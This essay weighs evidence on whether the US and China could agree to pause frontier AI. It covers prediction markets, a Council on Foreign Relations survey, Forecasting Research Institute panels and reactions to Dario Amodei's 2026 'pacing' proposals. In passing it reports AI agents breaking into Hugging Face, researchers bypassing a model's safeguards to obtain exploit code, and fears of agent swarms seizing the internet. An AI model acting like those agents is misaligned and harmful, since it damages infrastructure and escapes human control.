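In early March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to restrict frontier research before 2027. Three days later it gave 6%. Only about six people had traded in the market at the first reading and ten at the second, so the drop is weak evidence of a large change in opinion. The moratorium market seems to have had about nine traders, and the market that gave a 25% chance of a pause by a major technology company had about three.

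Even Kalshi's pause market, where people bet real money, had only $4 of trading in the 24 hours before ClearMarket's June reading. Asterisk (2026) notes that prediction markets become more accurate as more people bet, and that Kalshi and Polymarket now handle billions of dollars a month. But little of that money goes to questions like these. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, sports accounted for 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume.

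Defenders of such markets can reply that a few well-informed traders may be enough, since anyone who sees a wrong price can profit by correcting it, but that incentive is weaker when the possible profit is tiny. Manifold's traders put the chance of a company pause at 12%, apparently in late 2024, when the Metaculus forecast for the same question was around 5%. Manifold had fallen to 4% by February 2025, so its traders did correct the price, though not quickly.

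Self-selection may bias the forecasts too, since people who answer questions about AI treaties in their spare time are probably more interested in AI risk than most, and some may let their wishes affect their answers. The one comment under the moratorium market reads "I hope so...". But forecasters, unlike survey respondents, lose points or money when they are wrong. Kalshi bars employees of the four labs and anyone with inside information from its market, which keeps the betting fair but excludes the people most likely to know that a pause is coming.

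A distant deadline can keep the price of an unlikely event too high. Suppose a trader is certain there will be no moratorium before 2034. With "yes" at 23%, she can buy "no" for 77 and collect 100 when the market closes, a gain of 30% over 7.8 years, or about 3.4% a year. Manifold uses play money, but she could still earn more with it on questions that close within weeks, so she has little reason to push the price down. A trader who expects human extinction without a moratorium has even less reason to buy "no", because she would not be alive to collect.

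Traders don't have to wait until 2034, because they can sell whenever the price moves in their favour. But in a market with nine people, there may be nobody whose trades would move it. Metaculus forecasters don't tie up any money, so this problem doesn't affect them in the same way. This may partly explain why their forecast for a treaty limiting AGI implies less than half the yearly chance that Manifold's forecast for a moratorium does, although the two questions also differ in what would count.

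## The Council on Foreign Relations survey on a binding AI treaty by 2035

Foreign policy experts usually know more about treaties than AI researchers or regular users of forecasting platforms do. In the spring of 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations asked about 350 of these experts how they expected frontier AI to be governed in 2035. Most expected the major countries to take separate approaches. The council also asked how likely a binding international treaty was, but its written results don't include the answers. Such a treaty would not necessarily pause AI development.

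### Who answered and when

The council emailed the survey to its individual and corporate members and to members of the Council of Councils, an international network of foreign policy institutes. It collected answers between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal count 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, but 119 respondents answered only the first two of the four sections. The questions about a treaty and who might bring one about were in the third section, so only about 240 people answered them.

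Of the 232 respondents who gave details about themselves, 84% were in North America and 3%, or about seven people, were in East Asia and the Pacific, although Brandt and Segal describe the respondents as voices from around the world. The survey is therefore almost no guide to how Chinese experts judge the chances of a deal. The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, had a much more international sample for its own ten-year forecast. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) drew on 447 people from 72 countries, about half of them US citizens.

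On a five-point scale, 73% of respondents gave themselves one of the top two ratings for familiarity with international relations, while 39% did so for technical developments in AI. That balance is arguably right for a question about treaties, but the respondents were not selected for accuracy in earlier forecasts.

The survey closed about a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and three months before company leaders called for a slowdown.

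### The treaty question

The Council on Foreign Relations survey *AI and the Next Global Order* asked how likely it was that "a multilateral treaty or convention will be in force" by 2035 to govern frontier AI. The treaty had to place legally binding obligations on its signatories regarding the development or deployment of frontier AI, and include a way of verifying or enforcing them beyond voluntary reporting. The council gave the example of the safeguards run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Respondents chose one of five answers, from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

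Neither the text of the full results nor the council's shorter summary gives the distribution of these answers. This is a serious gap because no other question in the survey covered how likely a binding agreement was. Most respondents probably chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", given their pessimism about governance in general. But a respondent could expect the major powers to disagree and still think a treaty among other countries was likely.

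The question does not require the United States or China to sign, so a treaty among thirty countries with no frontier labs could meet its conditions. A treaty between only the United States and China would not be multilateral in the usual sense, so those two governments could agree to halt development and the correct answer to the council's question could still be "no".

These details also make it hard to compare the survey with the forecasting platforms. Metaculus' 58% forecast, for example, was for an AI treaty signed by both the United States and China by 2035. The council's question is stricter about the treaty itself, which must be in force and include more than voluntary reporting, but looser about who has to join.

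### Binding duties without a pause

A binding treaty on frontier AI could require companies to test models before release, protect them from theft or report accidents, with inspectors to check compliance, and still let them build more capable systems. Some proposals come closer to a pause. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a "conditional" treaty, with requirements that apply only to development above a set threshold of computing power, but a developer that met them could presumably continue.

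The comparison with the IAEA may have led respondents to imagine a treaty like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons while other members promise not to acquire any and accept inspections. A similar AI treaty would stop new countries from reaching the frontier but let the leaders keep developing advanced AI. Some respondents seem to have had this in mind, since 43% thought a binding treaty would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands, and Brandt and Segal suggest they were reasoning from Cold War arms control.

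*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that each country settled the details of inspections with the IAEA separately, outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI treaty could likewise come into force years before its inspections began, and the council's question doesn't make clear whether the treaty would count before then.

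A global pause set out in a multilateral treaty would meet the council's conditions, but so would many other treaties. A respondent should therefore give the treaty question at least as high a probability as such a pause, and perhaps a much higher one. If the council published the answers, they would give a rough upper limit on the chance of a pause by multilateral treaty, but not on the chance of one agreed between two governments or based on parallel national laws.

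The questionnaire also discouraged respondents from thinking about a long pause. In an opening note on terminology, the council told them that by 2035 "the frontier will have advanced considerably" and asked them to reason about the capabilities that would exist then. Anyone who expected development to stop in 2027 would have had to set that expectation aside. The AI Impacts surveys had a comparable condition, but the council's is weaker because it allows for a halt that begins in 2033, after years of progress. Development has also not stopped in any of the four possible futures the council described, which combine concentrated or widespread capabilities with coherent or fragmented governance.

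### Why respondents expected little common governance

For the main governance question, respondents moved a slider between two descriptions of 2035, one in which all major countries follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms and one in which each major country runs its own competing framework. The published results score full coherence as 100, although the questionnaire scored it as 0. On the published scale, more than 80% of responses were below 50, and 52% were below 30. The mean was 32 and the median 29.

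The Council on Foreign Relations summary reports that more than 80% of respondents expect governance to be fragmented. That fairly describes those who gave scores below 30, but about three in ten gave scores between 30 and 50 and may have expected a mixture of shared and competing rules. The summary also omits that respondents had modest confidence in their estimates.

The slider measures how closely countries' rules match, not how strict they are. If the United States and China each banned large training runs under separate laws, development there would stop despite fragmented governance, whereas identical permissive rules in every major country would be fully coherent and stop nothing. Still, a global pause that countries agreed on and verified would require common, enforceable rules on at least the pause itself. Respondents who doubted that the major countries would share rules in general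 therefore had reason to doubt that they would agree to a pause, the most demanding rule.

Only 5% of respondents expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions, on which enforcement of a treaty would depend, to have kept pace with AI by 2035. Brandt and Segal reported this under the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing", although the question was about 2035 rather than the present. The other 95% includes anyone who chose "neither lagging nor keeping pace", one of the five possible answers.

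The number of parties to an agreement would depend on how many actors can build frontier AI. In the survey, 46% of respondents expected two or three actors to remain at the frontier, while 54% expected the capability to spread to dozens, which would make a pause much harder to negotiate and police. The narrow majority for wide diffusion came from the oldest respondents. Only 32% of those aged 65 and over, the largest age group, expected concentration. Combining the two groups between 35 and 64 gives about 57%, so without the oldest respondents, the majority would have expected concentration.

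### The most likely route to an unlikely agreement

The council asked which actor or coalition would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035. Respondents could choose a US–China bilateral agreement, the European Union, a process led by the United Nations, or one of four other answers. The most common answer was a US–China agreement, though the text of the results doesn't give the percentage.

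Because the question began with "if", someone who thought a binding framework almost impossible could still choose the US–China route. The chance of a framework by that route is the product of two probabilities:

P(framework driven by the US and China) = P(framework) × P(driven by the US and China | framework)

Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 10% chance of any framework, and a 40% chance that the United States and China will have driven it if there is one. The chance of a framework by that route is then 4%, so it could be the most likely of the seven routes and still be very unlikely.

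The summary omits the "if" but adds that a US–China agreement is "a dim prospect", given relations between the two countries. This is Brandt and Segal's own judgement, and it makes clear that the most likely route is still unlikely. In September, their colleague Chris McGuire, who led US policy towards China on AI at the National Security Council under President Biden, called an agreement governing AI development "exceedingly unlikely under current strategic conditions" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*.

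### An accident as the trigger

The summary's claim about accidents departs furthest from the questionnaire. The Council on Foreign Relations says that more than 70% of respondents called a serious AI accident "the most likely trigger for change", but respondents were not asked which trigger was most likely. They rated how much each of seven possible events, including a US–China military conflict and the nationalisation of a leading lab, would shift their estimates if it happened within three years. They did not estimate how likely any of the events was.

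In the full results, more than 70% thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent, and just as many thought a binding treaty would. Only 9% expected an accident to have minimal effect, so up to a fifth may have expected one to make governance more fragmented, perhaps because governments would blame each other or act alone. Respondents were less sure about mass protests against AI, with 44% expecting them to make governance more coherent and 35% expecting minimal effect.

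Most respondents believed that an accident would push countries towards common rules, but the survey does not show how many expected an accident. It also does not show that they thought the new rules would stop development. Most also expected that an accident would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands, which fits tighter control over who builds it at least as well as it fits a halt. Brandt and Segal's conclusion that "things will get worse before they start to get better" also depends on an accident being likely.

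Other forecasters have linked accidents to regulation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some participants expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. Participants in the 2023 Metaculus workshop thought a moderate catastrophe would raise the probability of US limits on computing power for training, but that it would remain below 50%.

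A warning helps only if it comes in time and governments can act on it. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, of whom 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system and 39% were sceptical. Several complained in written comments that no framework existed for acting on an identified risk. Although 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, only 44% had confidence in international coordination as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, the lowest figure for any measure in the survey.

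The Hugging Face break-in is an early, imperfect test of whether an accident would lead to common rules. It arguably fits the questionnaire's description of a serious "accident or security incident with international repercussions". By September, a series of incidents and warnings had brought the risk of self-improving AI to the centre of public debate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. That month the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither measure includes enforcement or verification. Respondents who expected an accident to change governance could reasonably argue that this one was too small, or that two months is too short a time to agree a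 treaty.

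## Expert forecasts that a government will restrict a model's release

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, asked experts how likely it was that a single government would restrict the release of a single AI system by 2030. The median forecast was 50%. This would be a much smaller step than the treaties that the Council on Foreign Relations was asking its own members about at the time. Two days after the institute's survey closed, the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, but this did not count under the survey's rules.

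### The panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, answers a new set of questions about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. The largest group, 119 people, works on AI policy, and the rest are computer scientists, economists and people in the AI industry. Twenty panelists work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

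LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters, most of whom earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The third group is about 1,400 members of the American public, largely people who were especially engaged in earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the US population.

On many questions, panellists give a range as well as a best guess. They name three values, which they think have a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of being too high. They also explain their reasoning in writing. In the first three surveys, or "waves", the experts' explanations averaged 92 words.

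The institute usually reports the median answer in each group, which can hide a lot of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' answers came from differences between forecasters, and the other half from each forecaster's own uncertainty. They found few differences between professions, but the early questions they analyzed were mostly about technology and its adoption, so this may not hold for questions about what governments will do.

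### Even odds by 2030

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

If "by 2034" means by the end of that year, the forecast covers about 8.5 years, and a 75% chance over that period works out to about 15% a year:

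1 − 0.25^(1/8.5) ≈ 0.15

That is roughly ten times the yearly chance that Metaculus forecasters gave to a US–China treaty limiting AGI. The gap makes sense because any one of three governments could meet the condition by acting once, without anyone else's agreement.

Panellists who expected an early restriction thought AI was already dangerous enough for a government to step in. As evidence, they cited Anthropic's decision earlier in 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public. They thought the earliest plausible trigger was Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which was due to take effect in August 2026 and would let the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

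Forecasters who expected a later date thought governments have less need to act when companies hold back dangerous models themselves. They also argued that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it. Those who expected an earlier date saw Anthropic's caution with Mythos as a reason for governments to act, so the two camps could disagree about the date even if they agreed that the model was dangerous.

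Experts in the same wave also forecast the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, far below the 50% for a restricted release by 2030. Combining medians this way is only approximate, but the experts evidently did not think a government would wait for a disaster on that scale before restricting a release. Participants in the 2023 Metaculus workshop, by contrast, built their story of a lasting pause around a disaster.

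### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day before the survey closed. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

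Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

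The restrictions did not last long. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, more than 100 of them according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the directive did not count, because the question was about restricting a release and Anthropic had already released the models. If the government had sent the same directive on 8 June, the answer might well have been "yes", but that would have depended on whether national security concerns counted as "safety grounds" and whether an order about foreigners counted as restricting a public release.

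The institute's heading for its results is much looser than the question. It refers to a 50% chance that "a major government restricts an AI release by 2030". Someone who read only the heading could reasonably have concluded on 12 June that this had just happened.

### A request instead of an order

The institute said it would watch what happened with OpenAI's next models, GPT-5.6, but that case proved harder to judge. OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) that, at the US government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners. It planned a general release within weeks and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

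Here the government stepped in before the public release, so the objection that ruled out the Anthropic directive does not apply. But the government made a request, and the institute's explanation of its ruling refers to a directive. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that OpenAI was "asked" to limit the rollout. A strict judge could therefore call this voluntary restraint, though a more lenient one could reply that the request put considerable pressure on OpenAI, since the same government had forced a rival's newest models offline two weeks earlier.

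A forecaster's score could depend more on who judges the outcome than on forecasting skill. Suppose a panellist gave a 5% chance of a restriction before the end of 2026, and nothing else that year could count as one. Her Brier score would be 0.0025, almost perfect, if the judge did not count the GPT-5.6 request as a restriction, and about 0.90, close to the worst possible, if the judge did.

Such requests may become routine. Anthropic has promised to let the government test its most capable models and their safeguards before release. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* predicted that government involvement would be the norm for new frontier models. If companies regularly delay releases when officials ask, the government will rarely need a formal order. That would support the panellists who expected a late date, even though officials would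 have more control over releases in practice.

### When a share of votes became a probability

The institute has had problems with wording before. In one of LEAP's first waves, in 2025, it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues at first reported as "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble that scenario.

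Critics pointed out that an expected share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. Her expected share is:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The forecaster should answer 26% if she wants the average share over both outcomes, and 10% if she wants the most likely share. If she misreads the question as asking for her own probability, she will answer 20%. One superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread the question, and others probably did too.

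The institute accepted the point and changed its report, which now gives 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". But it defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast AI has advanced, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. It also argued that a panellist with unusual views can still usefully predict what the others will say. One co-author said the mistake did not greatly affect the report's results, which is fair, since this was one of 18 questions. However, readers still can't tell which question each person thought they were answering.

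Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* made a related complaint that the institute's blog post on Wave 5 left out nuance that was in the full report. Good Judgment has a stake in this because its business relies on human superforecasters, and Wave 5 included a question about when AI would beat them.

The question about restricted releases doesn't have the flaw the critics found, because it concerns an event rather than a vote. But the 50% figure also comes from a blog post that summarises the question in one sentence, and the June cases show that the full wording can matter a lot.

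### One blocked release and a halt to training

The forecast would not measure the chance of a global pause even if the question were perfectly clear, because a government can restrict a release while every company keeps training new models. The June directive restricted who could use two Anthropic models but did not limit what Anthropic could build. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 while the directive was still in force. The question also leaves out China, which would have to take part in any global pause.

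A global pause could also happen without a government blocking a release. If governments limited the computing power that companies could use for training, there might be no new model to block, and companies could keep selling their existing ones.

The chance of a pause therefore depends on two further numbers that the panel was not asked for:

P(pause) = P(pause | restriction) × P(restriction) + P(pause | no restriction) × P(no restriction)

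The panel's forecast of a 50% chance of a restriction by 2030 is equally consistent with a low chance of a pause by then and a much higher one. If the chance of a pause is 4% with a restriction and 1% without one, the overall chance is 2.5%. If those two figures are 20% and 10%, it is 15%.

The June directive is still some evidence of what governments can do. In 2023 Anthony Aguirre said the brakes did not exist, and in 2026 the US government used export controls to take a leading model offline within a day. But export controls are designed to keep a technology from foreigners. When the government approved Fable 5 again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the work would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". A government with that aim may restrict a model to protect its lead, but a global pause would require it to stop extending that lead. Anthropic was more hopeful, suggesting that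 its work with the government might offer the beginnings of a template for global coordination.

### The wave after the directive

The panel answered Wave 10 between 16 June and 7 July, while the government was lifting its restrictions on Anthropic, but the topic was the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists questions on disease, life expectancy, economic growth, the value of AI to its users and life satisfaction, but none on a pause or a treaty.

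The questions closest to this subject in the two waves compare slow and rapid AI progress. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill about 500,000 people in 2050, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. But in Wave 9, the median expert also gave a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 2% if it is slow.

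These figures suggest which benefits and harms a slowdown might prevent, but they are not estimates of a pause's effects. Progress could be slow because the research is difficult, even if companies are competing as hard as they can. A pause that began in 2029, after three years of rapid progress, would also not fit the slow scenario.

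## The September 2026 calls for a slowdown and the experts the press consulted

Three weeks after the Forecasting Research Institute closed its tenth survey wave, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published a letter asking for the means to slow AI development. In September the heads of several of those companies called for a slowdown, and journalists and think tanks asked experts whether one could happen. Only a handful of experts addressed that question, and they gave reasons rather than probabilities. Most of them doubted that a slowdown could happen.

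### From Davos to the employees' letter

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an agreement to slow down was feasible. Lensen expressed a similar view in New Zealand eight months later.

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were concerned with "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Someone could sign the letter while hoping never to use that option,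 or while doubting that governments would ever create it.

Amodei signed, as did his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026), who copied the list that day, reported that 867 of the first 1,134 signatories gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. A day later the total was 1,224. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi called the letter the most important open letter in years and said it had noticeably raised his hopes for humanity's survival, partly because he took the number of signatures as evidence of what insiders would support. The total doesn't show how many employees read the letter and decided not to sign, so it can't substitute for a poll of the companies' staff.

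### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons for having changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next generation. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the entire internet and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

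He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, for example from the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, examine how it trains its models and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
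3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they can, while taking seriously the problem of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he considered them the key to verifying any promise about pacing. AP reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

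Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available at the time. In his view, current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

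In the third step, Amodei ranked international agreements. At the top, above a speed limit on self-improving systems, he placed what AP quotes as a "full pacing, or even 'pause'", in which governments would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development. He considered this the hardest to achieve. Even this could fall short of a global pause, since a government can substantially limit the rate of progress without stopping it.

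He argued for the speed limit on the grounds that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so could make everyone much safer. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He was arguing that rivals could accept a modest limit, and he did not extend the argument to a halt.

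Two months later, Amodei (2026) confirmed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. These mostly explain why he doesn't want a pause. Only the first bears on whether one could happen, and only if those states would refuse to stop.

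Amodei's view on feasibility is informed, but he also has a stake in the answer. In December, thezvi argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier. Still, Amodei had expressed similar doubts about feasibility at Davos, before he began campaigning for a slowdown.

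### What the endorsements covered

Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support. But they did not all support the same thing, and none called for a halt.

Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI too would accept embedded evaluators. He wrote that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because precautions such as monitoring are worth the delay. The slowdown he described would be a side effect of safety work, without an agreed limit on speed.

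Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

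People in the industry below the level of chief executive seem to have been pessimistic. MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* reports that everyone its reporter heard from said that even if their own company paused, others would not, and it would be left behind. This hints at what insiders expect, though the article doesn't show how many people "everyone" was or where they worked.

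### Whom the reporters asked

Of the five people AP quoted, only Sandra Wachter, professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, said clearly whether a slowdown was feasible. She thought it possible "in theory", but considered the coordination it would need between companies and governments "highly unrealistic", given "the current state of the world". She suggested measures that don't depend on an agreement, such as holding companies accountable for the risks of their technology and limiting data centres' access to electricity and water. A single government could adopt these, though it would slow only the companies it can regulate.

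Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, said the comparison with an arms race creates an "existential adversary". Elham Tabassi, who directs AI work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, worried about whether outsiders could check what companies do. She said auditing would remain voluntary and under company control until companies settle and publish their commitments. She also wanted more investment in scientifically valid ways of testing models, because regulation would have less force without them.

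The other two run AI companies. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs in one country would end up writing the rules for everyone, protected by a waiver from competition law. His objection is that Amodei's plan is unfair, which doesn't imply that it would fail. Zahra Timsah of i-GENTIC AI was the most hopeful, because competing chief executives had found common ground within days and senators from both parties were proposing forms of oversight. But she also said, "Will it really work? I don't know."

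As Tribe records, New Zealand's Science Media Centre asked experts whether a global agreement to slow AI development was achievable, how one would work and what precedents there were. Lensen found such an agreement hard to imagine. He thought the closest precedents in AI were the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the summits that followed in Seoul and Paris, but said that these, like the annual climate conferences, had not brought systemic change. He did not advise giving up, and wanted New Zealand to work with other middle-sized powers.

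For *Pacing The Frontier*, the technology news site TechRadar consulted people who sell security and software. One of them, John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, argued that the United States and China both have enormous incentives to keep going. He said limits that one company or country adopts will have "a very difficult time holding" until those two governments and the major labs negotiate together. Strand presumably knows a great deal about computer intrusions, which is relevant to that summer's incidents but much less relevant to what the two governments might sign.

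CNA consulted a computing professor at the National University of Singapore, among others, and led its summary with one expert's comparison to Cold War nuclear treaties. The Atlantic Council asked its own staff and fellows. It published *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) on 14 September and *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) later that day. The second title continues "Don't count them out either", which is a sensible hedge, but a reader could equally well take it to mean a 5% or a 35% chance.

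Chinese experts appeared less often in the Western coverage. The state-run Chinese newspaper *Global Times* quoted two in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, said that American firms wanted a slowdown because Chinese models were catching up. He predicted that "No company will actually slow down", since each wants the others to stop while it continues. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway risk a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Amodei's essay gives their suspicion some support, since it calls for both coordination and tighter limits on China's access to chips. But both experts also agreed with their government, which had just dismissed the calls as fearmongering, and a state newspaper is unlikely to quote experts who disagree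 with the government.

### The reasons, and the missing probabilities

Reporters added their own reasons. AFP's explainer, which Geo News published as *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), lists competition, the US government's reluctance and geopolitics. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues from precedent that commercial rivals restrain themselves less readily than scientific ones. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, scientists working on new DNA techniques did much to keep research from running ahead of safety. Pressure to catch up with Airbus, however, led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max.

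| Reason for doubt | Who gave it | The argument |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | Reese and Strand; Wachter and Lensen in more general terms | The United States and China treat AI as an arms race, or world politics is too hostile for an agreement |
| Profit | Reporters for AP; Homeland Security Newswire | Companies that hold back lose ground just as they prepare to sell shares to the public |
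| Distrust | Strand; the industry contacts in MyJoyOnline | Nobody slows down without believing that the others will too |
| Difficulty of checking | Tabassi; the reporter in MyJoyOnline | Companies control what outsiders see, and it is unclear who would police them |
| Suspicion of motives | Ma and Li; Lensen more cautiously | The leading companies want to hold back competitors |
| No agreed meaning | Ed Zitron of EZ Primary Research, in MyJoyOnline | Nobody has explained what a "slowdown" would consist of |

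None of the first five people AP quoted, nor Strand, Lensen, Zitron, Ma or Li, attached a probability to their views. Ma came closest, since "no company" implies a probability near zero. Wachter's "highly unrealistic" and Lensen's "really hard to see" could each mean 1% or 15%, and 15% isn't far from the 23% that Manifold's traders gave to a moratorium before 2034.

They also gave no deadline, so Wachter or Lensen could consistently think an agreement unlikely by 2028 and quite possible by 2040.

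They were also judging different events. Lensen was asked about a global agreement to slow down, Strand discussed limits that individual companies or countries might adopt, and Ma predicted what companies would do. Nobody was asked about a halt. But a global pause would require at least as much cooperation as an agreed slowdown, so anyone who doubts that the leading countries and companies could slow down together has at least as much reason to doubt a pause.

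The table includes profit mainly because reporters raised it. AP's reporters list "profit motivations" among the obstacles, but none of their five experts gives profit as a reason why a slowdown would fail. The reason may still be valid, but a reader of the article could wrongly conclude that the experts had stressed it.

CNA's expert used the nuclear treaties to show how hard a slowdown would be, while Amodei used them to show that rivals can agree on limits without giving up their security. Strand recalled that in 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard illustrated where nuclear weapons technology might lead by describing a "cobalt bomb" that could make the Earth uninhabitable. Eventually, Strand said, the consequences became serious enough that competing nations had to start talking about limits. On that reading, rivalry makes an early agreement unlikely, but a later one could be possible once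 both governments are frightened enough.

### The case that it could be done

In October 2026, Mint published an article arguing that a pause is feasible. It starts from the opposing view that regulation is unlikely to work and that the United States and China, each desperate not to fall behind, could not sustain a pause even if one were possible in principle. Showing that governments could begin and sustain a pause would not show that one is likely, because governments often decline to do things that are feasible.

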